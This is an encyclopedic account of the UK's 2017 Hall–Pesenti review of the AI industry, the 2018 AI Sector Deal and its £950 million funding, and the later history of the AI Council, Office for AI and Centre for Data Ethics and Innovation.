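# The UK's 2017 Hall–Pesenti review and 2018 AI Sector Deal

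## How the review was commissioned and what it recommended

*Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK* (2017), usually called the Hall–Pesenti review, was an independent report to the British government by the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the AI executive Jérôme Pesenti. It made 18 recommendations for helping the country's AI companies grow and getting other organisations to use AI. The government responded in April 2018 with the AI Sector Deal, a package of up to £950 million from public funds, industry and universities. The deal also included three new bodies: the AI Council, the Office for AI, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

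Hall was Regius Professor of Computer Science at the University of Southampton and had been the first person from outside North America to lead the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society. Pesenti had co-founded Vivisimo, a search company that IBM bought, and then led the development of IBM's Watson platform. In 2017 he ran BenevolentTech, the technology division of BenevolentAI, a British company that used AI in scientific discovery.

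### From industrial policy to an AI review

The review grew out of a change in economic policy set out in *Building our Industrial Strategy*, a green paper (consultation document) that Theresa May's government issued in January 2017. British productivity lagged behind that of Germany, France, the United States and Italy, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted later that year. One of the government's remedies was the Sector Deal, an agreement in which ministers and a single industry each commit to actions meant to raise that industry's productivity. Ministers asked industries for proposals, but New Power's *Industrial strategy aims to cut energy costs* reported that the business department, BEIS, said the deals would include no extra funding and promised only to "respond positively to compelling propositions".

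An industry that wanted a deal needed someone to negotiate it. The LEP Network, which represented England's local enterprise partnerships, listed clear and identifiable leadership as the first principle of a deal. Car makers had the Auto Council and builders had the Construction Leadership Council, but AI had no such body. It was also doubtful whether AI was a sector at all, since banks, hospitals and law firms used it as well as start-ups. Ministers treated it as a technology in the green paper. According to IMechE, the mechanical engineers' institution, robotics and AI were listed with smart energy and 5G as candidates for the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund, which paid for research and development. Reviews were already under way in five other areas, including life sciences, nuclear power and the creative industries.

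The government commissioned a separate review of AI through its Digital Strategy of 1 March 2017, which applied the green paper's principles to the digital economy. Ministers had previewed the review three days earlier in a press release, *£17 million boost for the UK's booming artificial intelligence sector*, which named Hall and Pesenti and said their work "could inform a sector deal". The review's practical purpose from the beginning was therefore to find out what AI firms and researchers wanted and turn it into a list that ministers could negotiate over, a job that a trade council did in older industries.

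Other governments were also making plans for AI. The Obama administration had published a national plan for AI research in October 2016. Canada put C$125 million into a Pan-Canadian AI strategy in its March 2017 budget, and in July China's State Council announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Hall and Pesenti weighed Britain's strengths in university research and its cluster of young companies against programmes like these, and argued that the country could lose its position if it did nothing.

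### What the brief left out

Hall and Pesenti had about seven and a half months for the review, a period that included a general election. They drew on more than 100 experts, whom BEIS later described as business leaders, academics and research councils. Such experts are a better source on the posts they cannot fill and the datasets they cannot get than on what patients, employees or customers might object to.

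Hall and Pesenti left ethics, robotics and the effects of AI on jobs outside the review. They said ethical questions lay beyond the scope and expertise of a review focused on industry. Other bodies were also addressing ethics. A House of Lords select committee was already holding an inquiry into AI, and the Royal Society and the British Academy had just finished a joint report on data governance, which Hall and Pesenti cited. Robotics was funded separately. In the February press release, ministers announced the review alongside £17.3 million for robotics and AI in universities, including Manchester's work on robots for nuclear sites and Imperial College London's work on surgical micro-robotics.

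The review's narrow brief had much to recommend it. At the launch, Pesenti called the proposals "deliberately specific" (UK government, *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry*, 2017), and many of them name the organisation that should act. Hall, a professor of computer science, and Pesenti, a company executive, would have had little authority on the future of employment. If they had tried to settle that question by October, they would probably have produced general principles, which a government department cannot easily fund.

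The review's focus on employers limited it most on jobs. Hall and Pesenti asked how many trained people the industry would need. They did not ask whether AI would take work away from other people, although Hall came close in the same press release, predicting that automation would accelerate "in every walk of life". Pesenti had not started from a neutral position either. When the government announced the review, he complained in GovInsider's *AI a priority in UK's digital strategy* of "unwarranted negative hype" around AI. The review, labelled "independent" on its cover, was independent of the civil service but not of the industry.

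The first reactions were friendly, and several came from organisations with a stake in the result. The Royal Society, in its *Response to 'Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK'* (2017), welcomed the review's close match with its own earlier report on machine learning, which had also called for funded master's courses and more PhD training. The Society had contributed to the review, so its agreement is not independent confirmation. Ottoline Leyser, who co-chaired the joint data governance report, responded by calling for a framework to manage risks to individuals and communities. The trade body techUK, in a statement carried by WiredGov, wanted the government to create more demand for AI and said that AI raised "profound social, legal and ethical questions" beyond the protection of personal data.

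Sue McLean, a technology partner at Baker McKenzie, criticised the review's brief in *AI Report* (2017), a commentary for the Society for Computers and Law. She wrote that the review did not go deeply into liability, accountability, privacy or the allocation of risk, and hardly touched on international cooperation. McLean did not want a general AI law and expected businesses to be relieved that Hall and Pesenti had not proposed one. But she warned that legal questions would arise as soon as anyone tried to carry out the recommendations, as they later did over data sharing.

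### The economic case

Ministers led their press release with an estimate that AI might add £630 billion to the British economy by 2035. Hall and Pesenti took the figure from Accenture, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI. Accenture had made its estimate in dollars, $814 billion, which the government had converted to £654 billion in February. The sterling figure therefore fell by £24 billion between the review's commissioning and its publication, although the underlying forecast had not changed. It was also unclear what the figure measured. Ministers wrote "by 2035", which a reader could take for a running total, while GovInsider wrote "in 2035", which would make it the extra output of a single year.

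Six weeks after the launch, BEIS's *Introduction to Sector Deals* (2017) cited a different estimate, that AI would add £232 billion by 2030. That is little more than a third of the first figure, though the end date is five years earlier, which accounts for some of the gap.

Forecasts like these support the modest claim that AI could matter a great deal to the economy and deserves a policy, but they cannot show what the 18 recommendations were worth. That would require an estimate of how much of the gain would arrive if the government did nothing, which neither figure provides. Ministers did not make this distinction when they presented the review as a way to "unlock £630 billion for the UK economy".

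Hall and Pesenti also used figures on venture capital, the money that investors put into young companies in return for shares. They reported £5,666 million in AI venture funding for 2010 to 2016, of which British firms received £294 million, or about 5%. That was an average of £42 million a year. Britain did rather well for the size of its economy, which produced between 3% and 4% of the world's output in those years, but it was far behind the United States.

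Totals this small can also change a lot with a few large transactions or a different definition of an AI company. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million, more than British AI firms raised from venture investors in all seven years, but an acquisition does not count as venture funding. The figures show that British AI companies were operating on modest sums, but not why. Shortages of investors, staff and data would each call for a different policy. None of the review's 18 recommendations was to set up an investment fund.

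### Data, and the design of the data trust

Hall and Pesenti sorted their recommendations into four groups: three on data, six on skills, three on research and six on uptake.

The review's recommendations on data addressed a mismatch between who held data and who wanted to use it. Machine-learning systems improve with training data, and hospitals, public agencies and large firms held most of the useful data in Britain, while many of the people who wanted to build something with it worked in small companies or universities. Holders had reasons to refuse access, since they might break data protection law or give away valuable data for too little. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had ruled that a London hospital trust broke the law when it gave DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients.

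The answer that Hall and Pesenti proposed was the data trust. In the UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017), the first item asks government and industry to develop such trusts as "proven and trusted frameworks and agreements" for exchanging data. The name misleads. The review's data trust was not a legal trust and not an institution that stored data. It was a set of relationships resting on a repeatable framework, and it was to work roughly like this:

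1. An organisation that holds data and one that wants to use it agree on a purpose, such as training a particular system.
2. They turn to a new Data Trusts Support Organisation for tools, templates and guidance, including advice on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law due to apply from May 2018.
3. With these they settle their terms: which data, for what use, under what safeguards, and who gets what share of the benefit.
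4. A trustee, by default the support organisation itself, helps to manage the arrangement.
5. The next pair of organisations begins from the same framework and does not have to negotiate everything afresh.

The last step makes the approach attractive. If fear and legal fees are what stop people from sharing data, a tested template makes every later agreement cheaper, and a third party trusted by both sides can reassure the data holder.

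McLean, SCL's commentator, doubted nearly all of the data trust proposal. McLean asked how a data trust differed from a contract between two parties and, if it was a contract, what the support organisation would do once they had signed. McLean also noted that the regulator already had the job of advising on the GDPR, and that the words "trust" and "trustee" invited confusion with existing trust law. McLean saw some use for templates within government, where consistency is useful, but thought private deals differed too much from one another. Sharing personal data between drug companies raises different problems from sharing sensor readings from an oil field, and large competitors who pool their data may face competition law problems.

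These objections concerned a real gap. Hall and Pesenti had described what a trust should achieve in more detail than its legal form, and they did not settle whom the trustee served when the two sides disagreed, or what the people described in the data could demand. The idea survived the criticism. In a 2022 debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)* (2022), Lord Clement-Jones credited the review with inventing data trusts and said that their development had to speed up.

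The other two data recommendations concerned research. Hall and Pesenti wanted publicly funded researchers to publish their underlying data in machine-readable form, with clear information about rights. They also proposed that the right to read published research should by default include the right to mine it (to copy and analyse large numbers of documents by computer), provided that the result did not replace the original work. British copyright law had allowed such text and data mining for non-commercial research since 2014, but a company that paid for a journal subscription might still need the publisher's permission to mine the articles.

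### Skills and research

Firms could not find enough people with advanced training, so Hall and Pesenti proposed ways to train and recruit more. Industry would pay for a master's programme, beginning with 300 students. Universities would find out whether employers and students wanted one-year conversion courses for graduates of other subjects. Government and universities would create at least 200 more PhD places, and a fellowship scheme would bring researchers from abroad. Hall and Pesenti also recommended online courses for people already in work and an effort to recruit a more diverse workforce.

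The PhD places and fellowships also served to train future teachers. Hall was still making this argument nine years later. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), she told MPs that AI professors "do not grow on trees" and that the country needed them to train the next generation.

Hall and Pesenti admitted that they had little evidence of how many people the industry needed. They based their forecast on annual growth rates of 15%, 36% and 62%, and called the method crude. Over five years, those rates would multiply a workforce by roughly two, five and eleven respectively. The forecast supported the argument that demand would rise and that some expansion of training carried little risk of producing unemployable graduates. But the range was too wide to show whether 200 extra PhD places were about right or a small fraction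 of the need. Such numbers make more sense as a first instalment that universities could manage.

The three recommendations on research addressed its fragmentation. British AI research was strong but scattered over many universities, so Hall and Pesenti asked that the Alan Turing Institute, founded in 2015 for data science, also become the national institute for AI. The other two proposals, Silicon UK reported at the time, were to standardise the transfer of intellectual property and to coordinate computing capacity for research. The intellectual property proposal concerned the negotiations that founders and investors go through when a company licenses an invention from a university or spins out of one. Coordinating computing capacity would let researchers pool their demand and bargain together.

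### Uptake and the AI Council

The last group of recommendations rested on the view that good AI companies do little for national productivity if nobody else uses their products. Many managers did not know what AI could do for them, and the public had cause to be wary of decisions that no one could explain. Hall and Pesenti therefore asked the ICO and the Turing Institute to write a framework for explaining decisions made with AI. McLean welcomed the proposal but suspected that one general framework would fit few actual cases, and pointed out that the ICO's remit did not cover systems that use no personal data. The review also recommended practical guidance for businesses, a programme to prepare the public sector, more export and investment support for AI firms, and Challenge Fund competitions to attract AI projects.

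The group also included a proposal for an AI Council, where industry, universities and government would meet. Hall wrote in an article for the National Infrastructure Commission that the council would bring the interested parties together and make sure someone carried the recommendations forward. It would also give AI the identifiable leadership that ministers expected of a sector. McLean objected that a single body could hardly suit every application, and expected industry and regulators to work through the implications of AI together in each sector, as they had already done in insurance with driverless cars.

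According to McLean's SCL commentary, the council would act as a "strategic oversight body" for AI and as a forum for discussing fairness, transparency and accountability. Hall and Pesenti advised against a separate ethics body for AI alone. There was a case for this, because AI raises many of the same issues as other uses of data, and the Royal Society and the British Academy had already proposed a body to oversee data use in general. But it meant that a council intended to help the industry grow, and which included people from that industry, would also be the place to discuss whether the industry behaved fairly. Hall and Pesenti proposed no new regulation, so they relied on existing regulators and on whatever the government might decide about data.

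On the day the review was published, ministers promised to consider its recommendations in talks "towards a potential Industrial Strategy sector deal". On 27 November 2017, the day the full Industrial Strategy appeared, BEIS announced that the government and the AI sector had agreed a deal. It was one of the first four sector deals, alongside those for life sciences, construction and the car industry. The detailed text followed in April 2018. Hall and Pesenti, who was by then vice president of AI at Facebook, co-signed the foreword to BEIS's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* (2018) with two cabinet ministers.

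## What the Sector Deal promised and how the £950 million was made up

The UK government's *AI Sector Deal* groups the review's recommendations under the five "foundations" of the Industrial Strategy: ideas, people, infrastructure, business environment and places. Under each, it lists actions for government and for industry separately. Under "people", for instance, the government promised £100 million for centres for doctoral training, where universities train PhD students in cohorts on a shared theme, and industry was to add an estimated £60 million.

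The doctoral centres show how a sector deal was supposed to work, with government and industry both putting up money for something they wanted. Much of the rest of the industry list required no spending. Companies would "continue to develop the broader ecosystem" and commit to a more diverse workforce, with no figure or date. More than 50 companies and organisations had contributed to the deal, according to the UK government's *Tech sector backs British AI industry with multi million pound investment* (2018), but only four people signed it, under the foreword, so it would have been hard to say who had broken the promise if the £60 million had never arrived.

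The deal cut the review's 300 industry-funded master's students to 200. The government went beyond the review's minimum for PhDs, promising 200 extra studentships a year by 2020–21 and at least 1,000 government-supported places "at any one time" by 2025. If a PhD takes about four years, 1,000 places means roughly 250 students starting each year. The press release described this as "1,000 new government funded AI PhDs", which could equally mean a single batch of 1,000.

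Pesenti thought the country needed far more PhD places. He told the Lords committee on AI, which published *AI in the UK* ten days before the deal, that the review's figures had come down after long discussions with civil servants, who wanted a number that universities could sustain. He said Britain should think in terms of "tens of thousands" of places within a decade.

The implementation plan had only four dates, and two of them (the publication of the review and of the Industrial Strategy) had already passed. The other two were the launch itself, with the new bodies and the first funding competitions, and an annual review in early 2019. Ministers fixed the £950 million total before any measures of success had been set, and left those measures to the Office for AI, the unit that would carry out the deal. The one-year update, the UK government's *AI Sector Deal* (2019), listed what officials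 had done so far but included no success measures and no account of the £950 million.

### Adding up the total

The headline figure combined up to £603 million of "newly allocated funding" with up to £342 million from existing budgets, for a total of up to £945 million. Ministers rounded this up to £0.95 billion in the deal and "almost £1 billion" in the Commons. By the afternoon, the digital secretary described a commitment "to the tune of a billion pounds" in *Matt Hancock speaking at the launch of the AI Sector Deal*. The £55 million difference between £945 million and £1 billion was more than the deal's funds for AI in services and for public-sector technology combined.

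The minister Lord Ashton told peers that about £300 million of the new money came from government and £303 million from "industry and the sector" (Hansard, 2018). He included £10 million for a Cambridge supercomputer in the £303 million, although two publicly funded research councils were partners in the machine.

The deal has no table that reconciles its programmes with the total. These are the main sums that ministers named in the deal and the press release:

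| Programme or investor | Public (£m) | Private (£m) | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research in data science and AI | 300 | – | From the engineering research council |
| 159 grants in AI technologies | 83 | – | From the same council |
| Alan Turing Institute | 42 | 30 | Public share announced in 2014 |
| Robotics and AI in extreme environments | 93 | 69 | Challenge Fund programme |
| Centres for doctoral training | 100 | 60 | Industry share is an estimate |
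| AI in services such as law and insurance | 20 | 12 | Announced in November 2017 |
| GovTech (new technology for public services) | 20 | – | Announced in November 2017 |
| Tech Nation (regional technology network) | 21 | – | Over four years |
| Chrysalix (Canadian venture capital firm) | – | 110 | Upper limit |
| IQE (semiconductor maker) | – | 38 | Part of a wider city deal |
| Global Brain (Japanese venture capital firm) | – | 35 | Over five years |
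| BT | – | 29 | Research centre with Ulster University |

The public column adds up to £679 million and the private column to £383 million. The total of £1,062 million is £112 million more than the headline figure of £950 million, so some of these sums must overlap or lie outside it.

The first two rows are the most likely to overlap. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) funds university research with public money, and its 159 AI grants look like part of its £300 million for data science and AI. The £83 million was the total value of the grants listed at the time, rather than a fixed fund. The European Commission's *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a country report compiled in early 2020, lists 179 grants worth £157 million for the same entry.

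The £342 million from existing budgets may be EPSRC's £300 million plus the Turing Institute's £42 million, which add up to exactly that figure. If so, more than a third of the deal was research funding that predated it, and the Turing Institute's share predated the review by more than three years. This is only an inference from the arithmetic, and the rest of the public money is harder to reconcile. Without the £83 million of grants, the remaining public rows total £254 million, less than the £300 million of new government money. Part of a £210 million programme for diagnosing disease early, some of which involved AI, may account for the gap.

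The private share is also hard to determine. Ministers put it at "almost £300 million", which could mean either the £273 million in the private column without Chrysalix, or the £286 million with Chrysalix but without BT, IQE and the Turing Institute's partners. Vanian (2018) reported in *Fortune* that Microsoft, IBM and Pfizer were among the American companies involved, but that the government had not disclosed how much each would invest.

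Several of the private sums were also weak evidence of a commitment to British AI. Chrysalix expected to invest 40% to 60% of a $250 million fund "through its European base", which did not commit it to spending that money in Britain. Global Brain's money was for young technology companies in general, including blockchain firms. IQE was building a semiconductor plant under an existing £1.2 billion agreement for the Cardiff region. Feldman (2018), in *UK Commits a Billion Pounds to AI Development*, pointed out the next day that some of the investment was "already happening organically", citing the expansion of Google and Amazon. Ministers had a better claim to credit for Global Brain's investment, because a government unit had helped the firm set up in London.

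### New money and repackaged money

When ministers presented the BEIS deal to the Commons, Labour's Liam Byrne concluded that it contained no new money, only sums already given to the research councils. In the Lords that afternoon, Ashton said that about two-thirds was new. They could both be right, because "newly allocated" can mean that officials had just assigned money to AI from a budget Parliament already knew about. The government had announced the funds for services and GovTech five months earlier, and the robotics programme in April 2017.

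Repackaging gives companies one list of what is on offer, and it can draw scattered programmes towards a common aim without a fight with the Treasury. Sector deals were supposed to bring no extra funding, so even £300 million of government money newly assigned to AI was more than the industry had reason to expect. The drawback of repackaging is that nobody can later tell what the deal achieved, because the results of a research grant that would have gone ahead anyway can't be credited to the deal.

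Interpreting a headline figure like this therefore requires knowing who is paying, over how many years, whether the sum is a ceiling, and how much of it would have been spent anyway. For the AI deal, the government disclosed the split between new and existing money, which not every such announcement includes, but gave no period for the total. A footnote made the Challenge Fund programmes subject to Treasury approval, so part of the package was not yet certain.

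Ministers also cited much larger sums alongside the deal. In *Margot James' statement on AI Sector Deal*, the digital minister mentioned £250 million for connected and autonomous vehicles and £1.7 billion for the whole Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund. The deal itself mentions £406 million for maths, digital and technical skills, over £1 billion for 5G and full-fibre broadband, and a £2.5 billion investment fund at the state-owned British Business Bank. These five sums total nearly £5.9 billion, about six times the value of the deal, and most of that money had no particular connection with AI.

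The Lords committee had asked the government to reserve part of the investment fund for growing AI companies. The UK *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) rejected this request because the fund was "sector agnostic" and could not favour one technology.

The £950 million included money from companies and universities, but the European Commission wrote in its country report that the British government had earmarked the full amount. The Commission added that the government had supplemented it with £1.7 billion from the Challenge Fund, which risks counting the robotics and services programmes twice, since both drew on that fund.

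### How the package compared

Blackman's *Brexit-bound UK follows EU with its own £1bn AI stimulus* notes that President Macron had announced a €1.5 billion plan for AI in France a month before the deal. Netimperative put this at £1.3 billion of government money over four years. Germany followed in November 2018 with €3 billion of federal funding up to 2025. The comparable British figure is the deal's public funding, about £640 million if all the existing budgets were public. That was roughly half the French sum, from an economy of similar size, and more than half of it came from existing budgets. The French and German totals should also be checked for private money and existing budgets.

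Governments continued to combine public and private money in this way. In 2025, City AM's *France races ahead of UK in AI push* compared a French total of €109 billion, from public and private sources, with a British pledge of £14 billion.

The House of Lords committee did not expect Britain to match American or Chinese spending and thought Germany and Canada fairer comparisons. Its report covered the policies the government had announced since November, most of which reappeared in the deal. The committee called them "a good base upon which to build" but wanted a clear roadmap, and worried that so many new institutions would overlap. It also warned that making the Alan Turing Institute the national centre for AI must not be "simply a matter of rebranding". David Barber, a fellow of the institute, had told the committee that the institute could not easily take on the role with its existing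 resources. In the deal, ministers supported the institute's plans to expand but did not name a new sum for them.

The committee's chair, Lord Clement-Jones, welcomed the deal in the Lords debate but called it "a packaging up for the sector rather than a new, dramatic development". He described the 200 extra PhDs as "the absolute bare minimum required".

### The recommendations that fell away

The deal contains no commitment on common university terms for licences and spin-out companies. The Lords committee had just endorsed the idea and wanted the Turing Institute to turn it into advice for universities. It had heard that the usual arrangement, in which a university takes a large stake in return for patents and support, suited AI badly because an AI researcher's main asset is often expertise rather than a patent. In their June reply, ministers agreed that universities should publish their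 principles but rejected a "one size fits all" approach, citing new research that found existing practice was working "reasonably well". Each university could therefore still set its own terms, which Hall and Pesenti had wanted to change.

The deal also contained nothing on the right to mine published research. This became one of the most bitter arguments in British AI policy once companies began training models that generate text, images and music on copyrighted work of every kind, though in 2017 it had looked like a technical dispute between researchers and journal publishers. In June 2022 the government said it would allow mining for any purpose, which went well beyond the review. Musicians, publishers and other rights holders objected, and ministers dropped the plan early in 2023. Talks on a voluntary code collapsed a year later. In December 2024 a new government proposed to permit mining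 unless the rights holder opted out, and met even stronger opposition. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then required ministers to report on the subject, and in March 2026 they reported that the opt-out was no longer their preferred option. Companies still had no general right to mine what they could lawfully read. The review's exception for products that replace the original works proved the difficult part, because a model trained on songs can produce songs that compete with them.

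The deal did not adopt the review's proposal for joint bargaining over computing. Instead, the government set up a board to advise on research computing and announced that Cambridge would open its £10 million supercomputer to AI companies. The press release called the machine new, but Feldman said it was almost certainly Wilkes2, already the country's most powerful academic supercomputer.

National computing capacity became a priority only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In 2023 the government began an AI Research Resource for scientists and start-ups, built around new machines in Bristol and Cambridge. Labour ministers shelved £1.3 billion of computing plans in August 2024, including a very large supercomputer in Edinburgh. But in January 2025 they promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030, and that June they revived the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million. Bristol's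 Isambard-AI, with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips, opened fully in July. In January 2026 the government announced another £36 million, more than three times the cost of the machine in the 2018 deal, to make Cambridge's supercomputer six times as powerful.

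## The three bodies set up to carry out the deal, and how they ended

The government set up three bodies to carry out the deal. The AI Council, a committee of experts from industry and universities, would advise ministers and press for progress. The Office for AI, a unit of civil servants, would deliver the programmes and report to the Council. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) would advise on the ethical use of data and AI. By the end of January 2025 none of the three still existed, although civil servants continued much of their work under other names.

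Hall and Pesenti had proposed only the Council. The CDEI partly met their objection to an ethics body for AI alone, because it covered all data-driven technology. It belonged to the Digital Charter, a separate government programme on rules for the online world. In the deal's foreword, ministers said they were creating it "in addition to this Sector Deal", but later in the document they listed it among the institutions that would oversee the deal's delivery.

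The Council's authority over the Office for AI was also weaker than it first appeared. In April 2018 ministers said the Council would "oversee and drive" the deal and the Office would report to it regularly. But the Office was also the Council's secretariat, so the Council depended for support on the civil servants it was supposed to oversee. By November 2018 the government had made the Office responsible for overseeing the deal. The change appears in a footnote to *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), the government's response to a public consultation. The footnote describes the Council as an expert committee that would provide leadership and dialogue. Ministers had not yet announced the Council's members.

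### The AI Council

The AI Council should have first met by the end of June 2018. Ministers had promised to announce its members before it met, but they named them only on 16 May 2019, in the UK government's *Leading experts appointed to AI Council*, and gave no date for a first meeting. The first meeting was therefore at least ten months late.

Tabitha Goldstaub, co-founder of a company that connected businesses with AI experts, chaired the Council. The 21 other members included Hall, the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, senior researchers from Microsoft and Amazon, executives from Ocado and Mastercard, and several university scientists. No member came from a trade union or a consumer group. Members did not formally represent their employers.

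The Council had no basis in law. According to the UK government's *AI Council* page, its three priorities were skills, data sharing and public understanding of AI, which included "tackling negative perceptions". This last task was awkward for a committee that also advised on data ethics, since some negative perceptions of AI might be correct.

The Council's best-known publication was the AI Roadmap of January 2021, a set of recommendations that preceded the government's National AI Strategy that September. It also worked with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, on legal mechanisms for looking after shared data, and with the Alan Turing Institute on a survey of people working in AI. During the pandemic it told ministers what AI start-ups needed.

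In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the Council sent the government a memo on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind such chatbots, urging ministers to act quickly to build national capability. A subgroup led by the machine-learning professor Neil Lawrence followed with a briefing, the AI Council's *The UK foundation Models Opportunity* (2023). Lawrence and four colleagues, including Hall, recommended that the country develop the means to test models before deployment, support open research and secure access to advanced models for national security. They also offered the Council's networks to help the government respond.

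Ministers instead promised to review the Council's role in the regulation white paper of March 2023, and the Council met for the last time on 21 June. Minutes from the AI Council (2023) record that a senior official said the department would now consult individual experts "on an ad hoc basis" and invite Council members to be among them. Members replied that any new structure should provide "critical challenge" and look ahead to new developments. The government announced the change on 7 July.

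### The Office for AI

The Office for AI began as a joint unit of the business department, BEIS, and the digital and culture department, DCMS, with no legal identity of its own. Its adviser was Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, according to the UK government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021). This gave the Office access to one of the world's leading AI researchers, but it also meant that the head of a Google-owned company was advising the unit that wrote British AI policy.

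The Office soon did much more than manage the deal. With advice from the Council, it developed the 2021 strategy. It then developed the March 2023 white paper, in which ministers proposed five principles for existing regulators to apply and no new AI regulator. A former member of the CDEI's board, speaking anonymously, said that the Office had struggled "to gain any traction with the government" and that its white papers had been repeatedly delayed. This is one person's account, quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board*, but the 2023 white paper shows why a delay could matter. ChatGPT came out while the paper was being prepared, and the paper appeared just as attention was moving to a kind of AI that its drafters had hardly considered.

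In February 2023 Rishi Sunak's government created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which took over AI policy. By that autumn, Hall had heard that the Office for AI had grown much larger but was occupied mainly with organising the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its name was already falling out of use by November, when two officials who appeared before a Lords committee gave their unit as the "AI policy directorate". On 6 February 2024 the government told Parliament, in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2024), that it would drop the "branding" of a separate Office for AI because AI had become central to the whole department's work.

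### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

Ministers promised the CDEI more independence than the other two bodies and committed to giving it a basis in an Act of Parliament, which they called the most effective way to secure its "long-term credibility, accountability and effectiveness". Until then it would be an advisory committee of DCMS, staffed by the department's civil servants. Its first chair, Roger Taylor, had to agree each year's work programme with the secretary of state. In return, the government undertook to respond to the CDEI's main recommendations within six months. The government's consultation response included no budget, though some respondents had called the initial funding modest.

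The consultation had drawn more than 100 replies and exposed a disagreement about the Centre's purpose. Some businesses thought the plans focused too much on ethics and too little on innovation. Charities and academics worried that a body with close links to industry could not challenge unethical practice. Ministers answered that ethics and innovation supported each other. They also told the CDEI to consider Britain's attractiveness to investors when giving advice, which lent some support to the charities' and academics' concern.

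The government commissioned the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's first two reviews in the 2018 Budget. One covered online targeting, the use of personal data to decide what people see on the internet, and the other covered bias in decisions made using algorithms. The Centre described much of this work as "directly informing government policy" in *Enabling trustworthy innovation to thrive in the UK* (2021). The bias review, published in November 2020, recommended requiring public bodies to disclose their use of algorithms in significant decisions about people.

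A year later the CDEI helped produce a voluntary algorithmic transparency standard, a common format for public bodies to explain what a tool does and how it affects their decisions. The former board member told reporters that few organisations had adopted it and that ministers had not even promoted it in their white paper. In February 2024 the government said it would require central departments to use the standard, which suggests that the design was sound but a voluntary scheme had not been enough.

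The CDEI also worked on AI assurance, meaning the testing, auditing and certification that let a buyer check a system without relying on the seller's word. It published a portfolio of assurance techniques in June 2023. Companies could use this work, but it was quite different from investigating where the law fell short, which had been the first of the Centre's functions in 2018.

The promised legislation never came. According to the former member, the board had assumed that the Centre would become independent. Instead, it moved entirely into DSIT in 2023. By then the board had dealt with four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state since its first appointments. It also lacked settled leadership. Edwina Dunn was interim chair in October 2021, according to minutes from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and Lawrence was interim chair when the board closed on 9 September 2023.

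The government did not announce the closure. Lawrence told Recorded Future News, which first reported it, that "there was no conversation with me" beforehand. Another member said the board learned of the decision at short notice, around August.

The Centre's staff carried on without a board. In February 2024, on the same day that the Office for AI lost its name, the CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. Officials explained in the UK government's *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024) that the new name reflected its role in developing tools for responsible adoption. The new name dropped the word "ethics", but the minister Murray (2025) later confirmed in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* that the unit's formal remit had stayed the same. The unit had about 33 full-time equivalent staff at the end of March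 2024.

DSIT broke up the unit in January 2025. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) set out where its work would go:

- The Government Digital Service, which runs shared technology for public bodies, took over responsible AI in the public sector and algorithmic transparency.
- A new AI Opportunities Unit took over assurance for the wider economy.
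- The department's digital inclusion team took over research on public attitudes.

There was a reasonable argument for placing specialists beside the people introducing AI, but it became hard to tell how much of the original work remained. When an MP asked how many people now did the unit's former job, Murray gave no number and replied that the unit's functions had no "direct equivalence" with those of the Government Digital Service. A day earlier, the minister had told Parliament that some of the unit's functions were embedded in the Service.

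### The argument over independent advice

Hall gave evidence to Parliament on 17 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. She told peers that the Council had gone, that the CDEI's board had been "quietly let go", and that the government no longer had an independent board advising it on AI (Communications and Digital Committee, *Large language models*, 2023). She could not say whether Britain had a functioning AI strategy. She thought she was still the national AI skills champion, but nobody had told her whether she was.

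Her larger complaint was about what she called the "March pivot". In the months after the white paper, ministers turned to the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. They set up a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. Hall thought this work was worthwhile but narrow, and feared the government was neglecting skills, education and present harms such as unregulated facial recognition. She wanted a new council, with different members if necessary, to "hold the Government's feet to the fire" on the whole strategy, rather than a wider remit for the taskforce.

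Hall was defending a body on which she had sat, and she said so. She cited Britain's fall from third to fourth in an international index of AI readiness, behind Singapore, but this was weak evidence of the effect of a policy change made a few months earlier. She also agreed that public funding for research and doctoral training was continuing. Her account of the shift itself, however, was hardly disputed. Jeremy Silver of Digital Catapult, a publicly funded innovation centre, said that officials he worked with had left other work to help with the summit.

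Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, gave the Communications and Digital Committee the government's answer on 28 November. He said that the Council members' terms had ended and that a committee meeting every quarter was too slow for the subject. Officials were always preparing for the next meeting or responding to the last one, whereas a pool of experts, including former members, could advise whenever the department needed them. He said that the CDEI's board had closed for much the same reasons.

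The explanation about fixed terms fits the CDEI better than the Council. Ministers had announced changes to the CDEI's board on 10 September 2021, according to the UK Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021), and it closed almost exactly two years later. Council members were supposed to serve for up to three years, according to the UK government's *AI Council* (2023), but 14 of the 16 who attended the last meeting had been on the original list four years earlier. Ministers had therefore been willing to keep them past the three-year limit. They could also have appointed successors to either board, so the end of a term was a convenient time to close each body but not a reason to close it.

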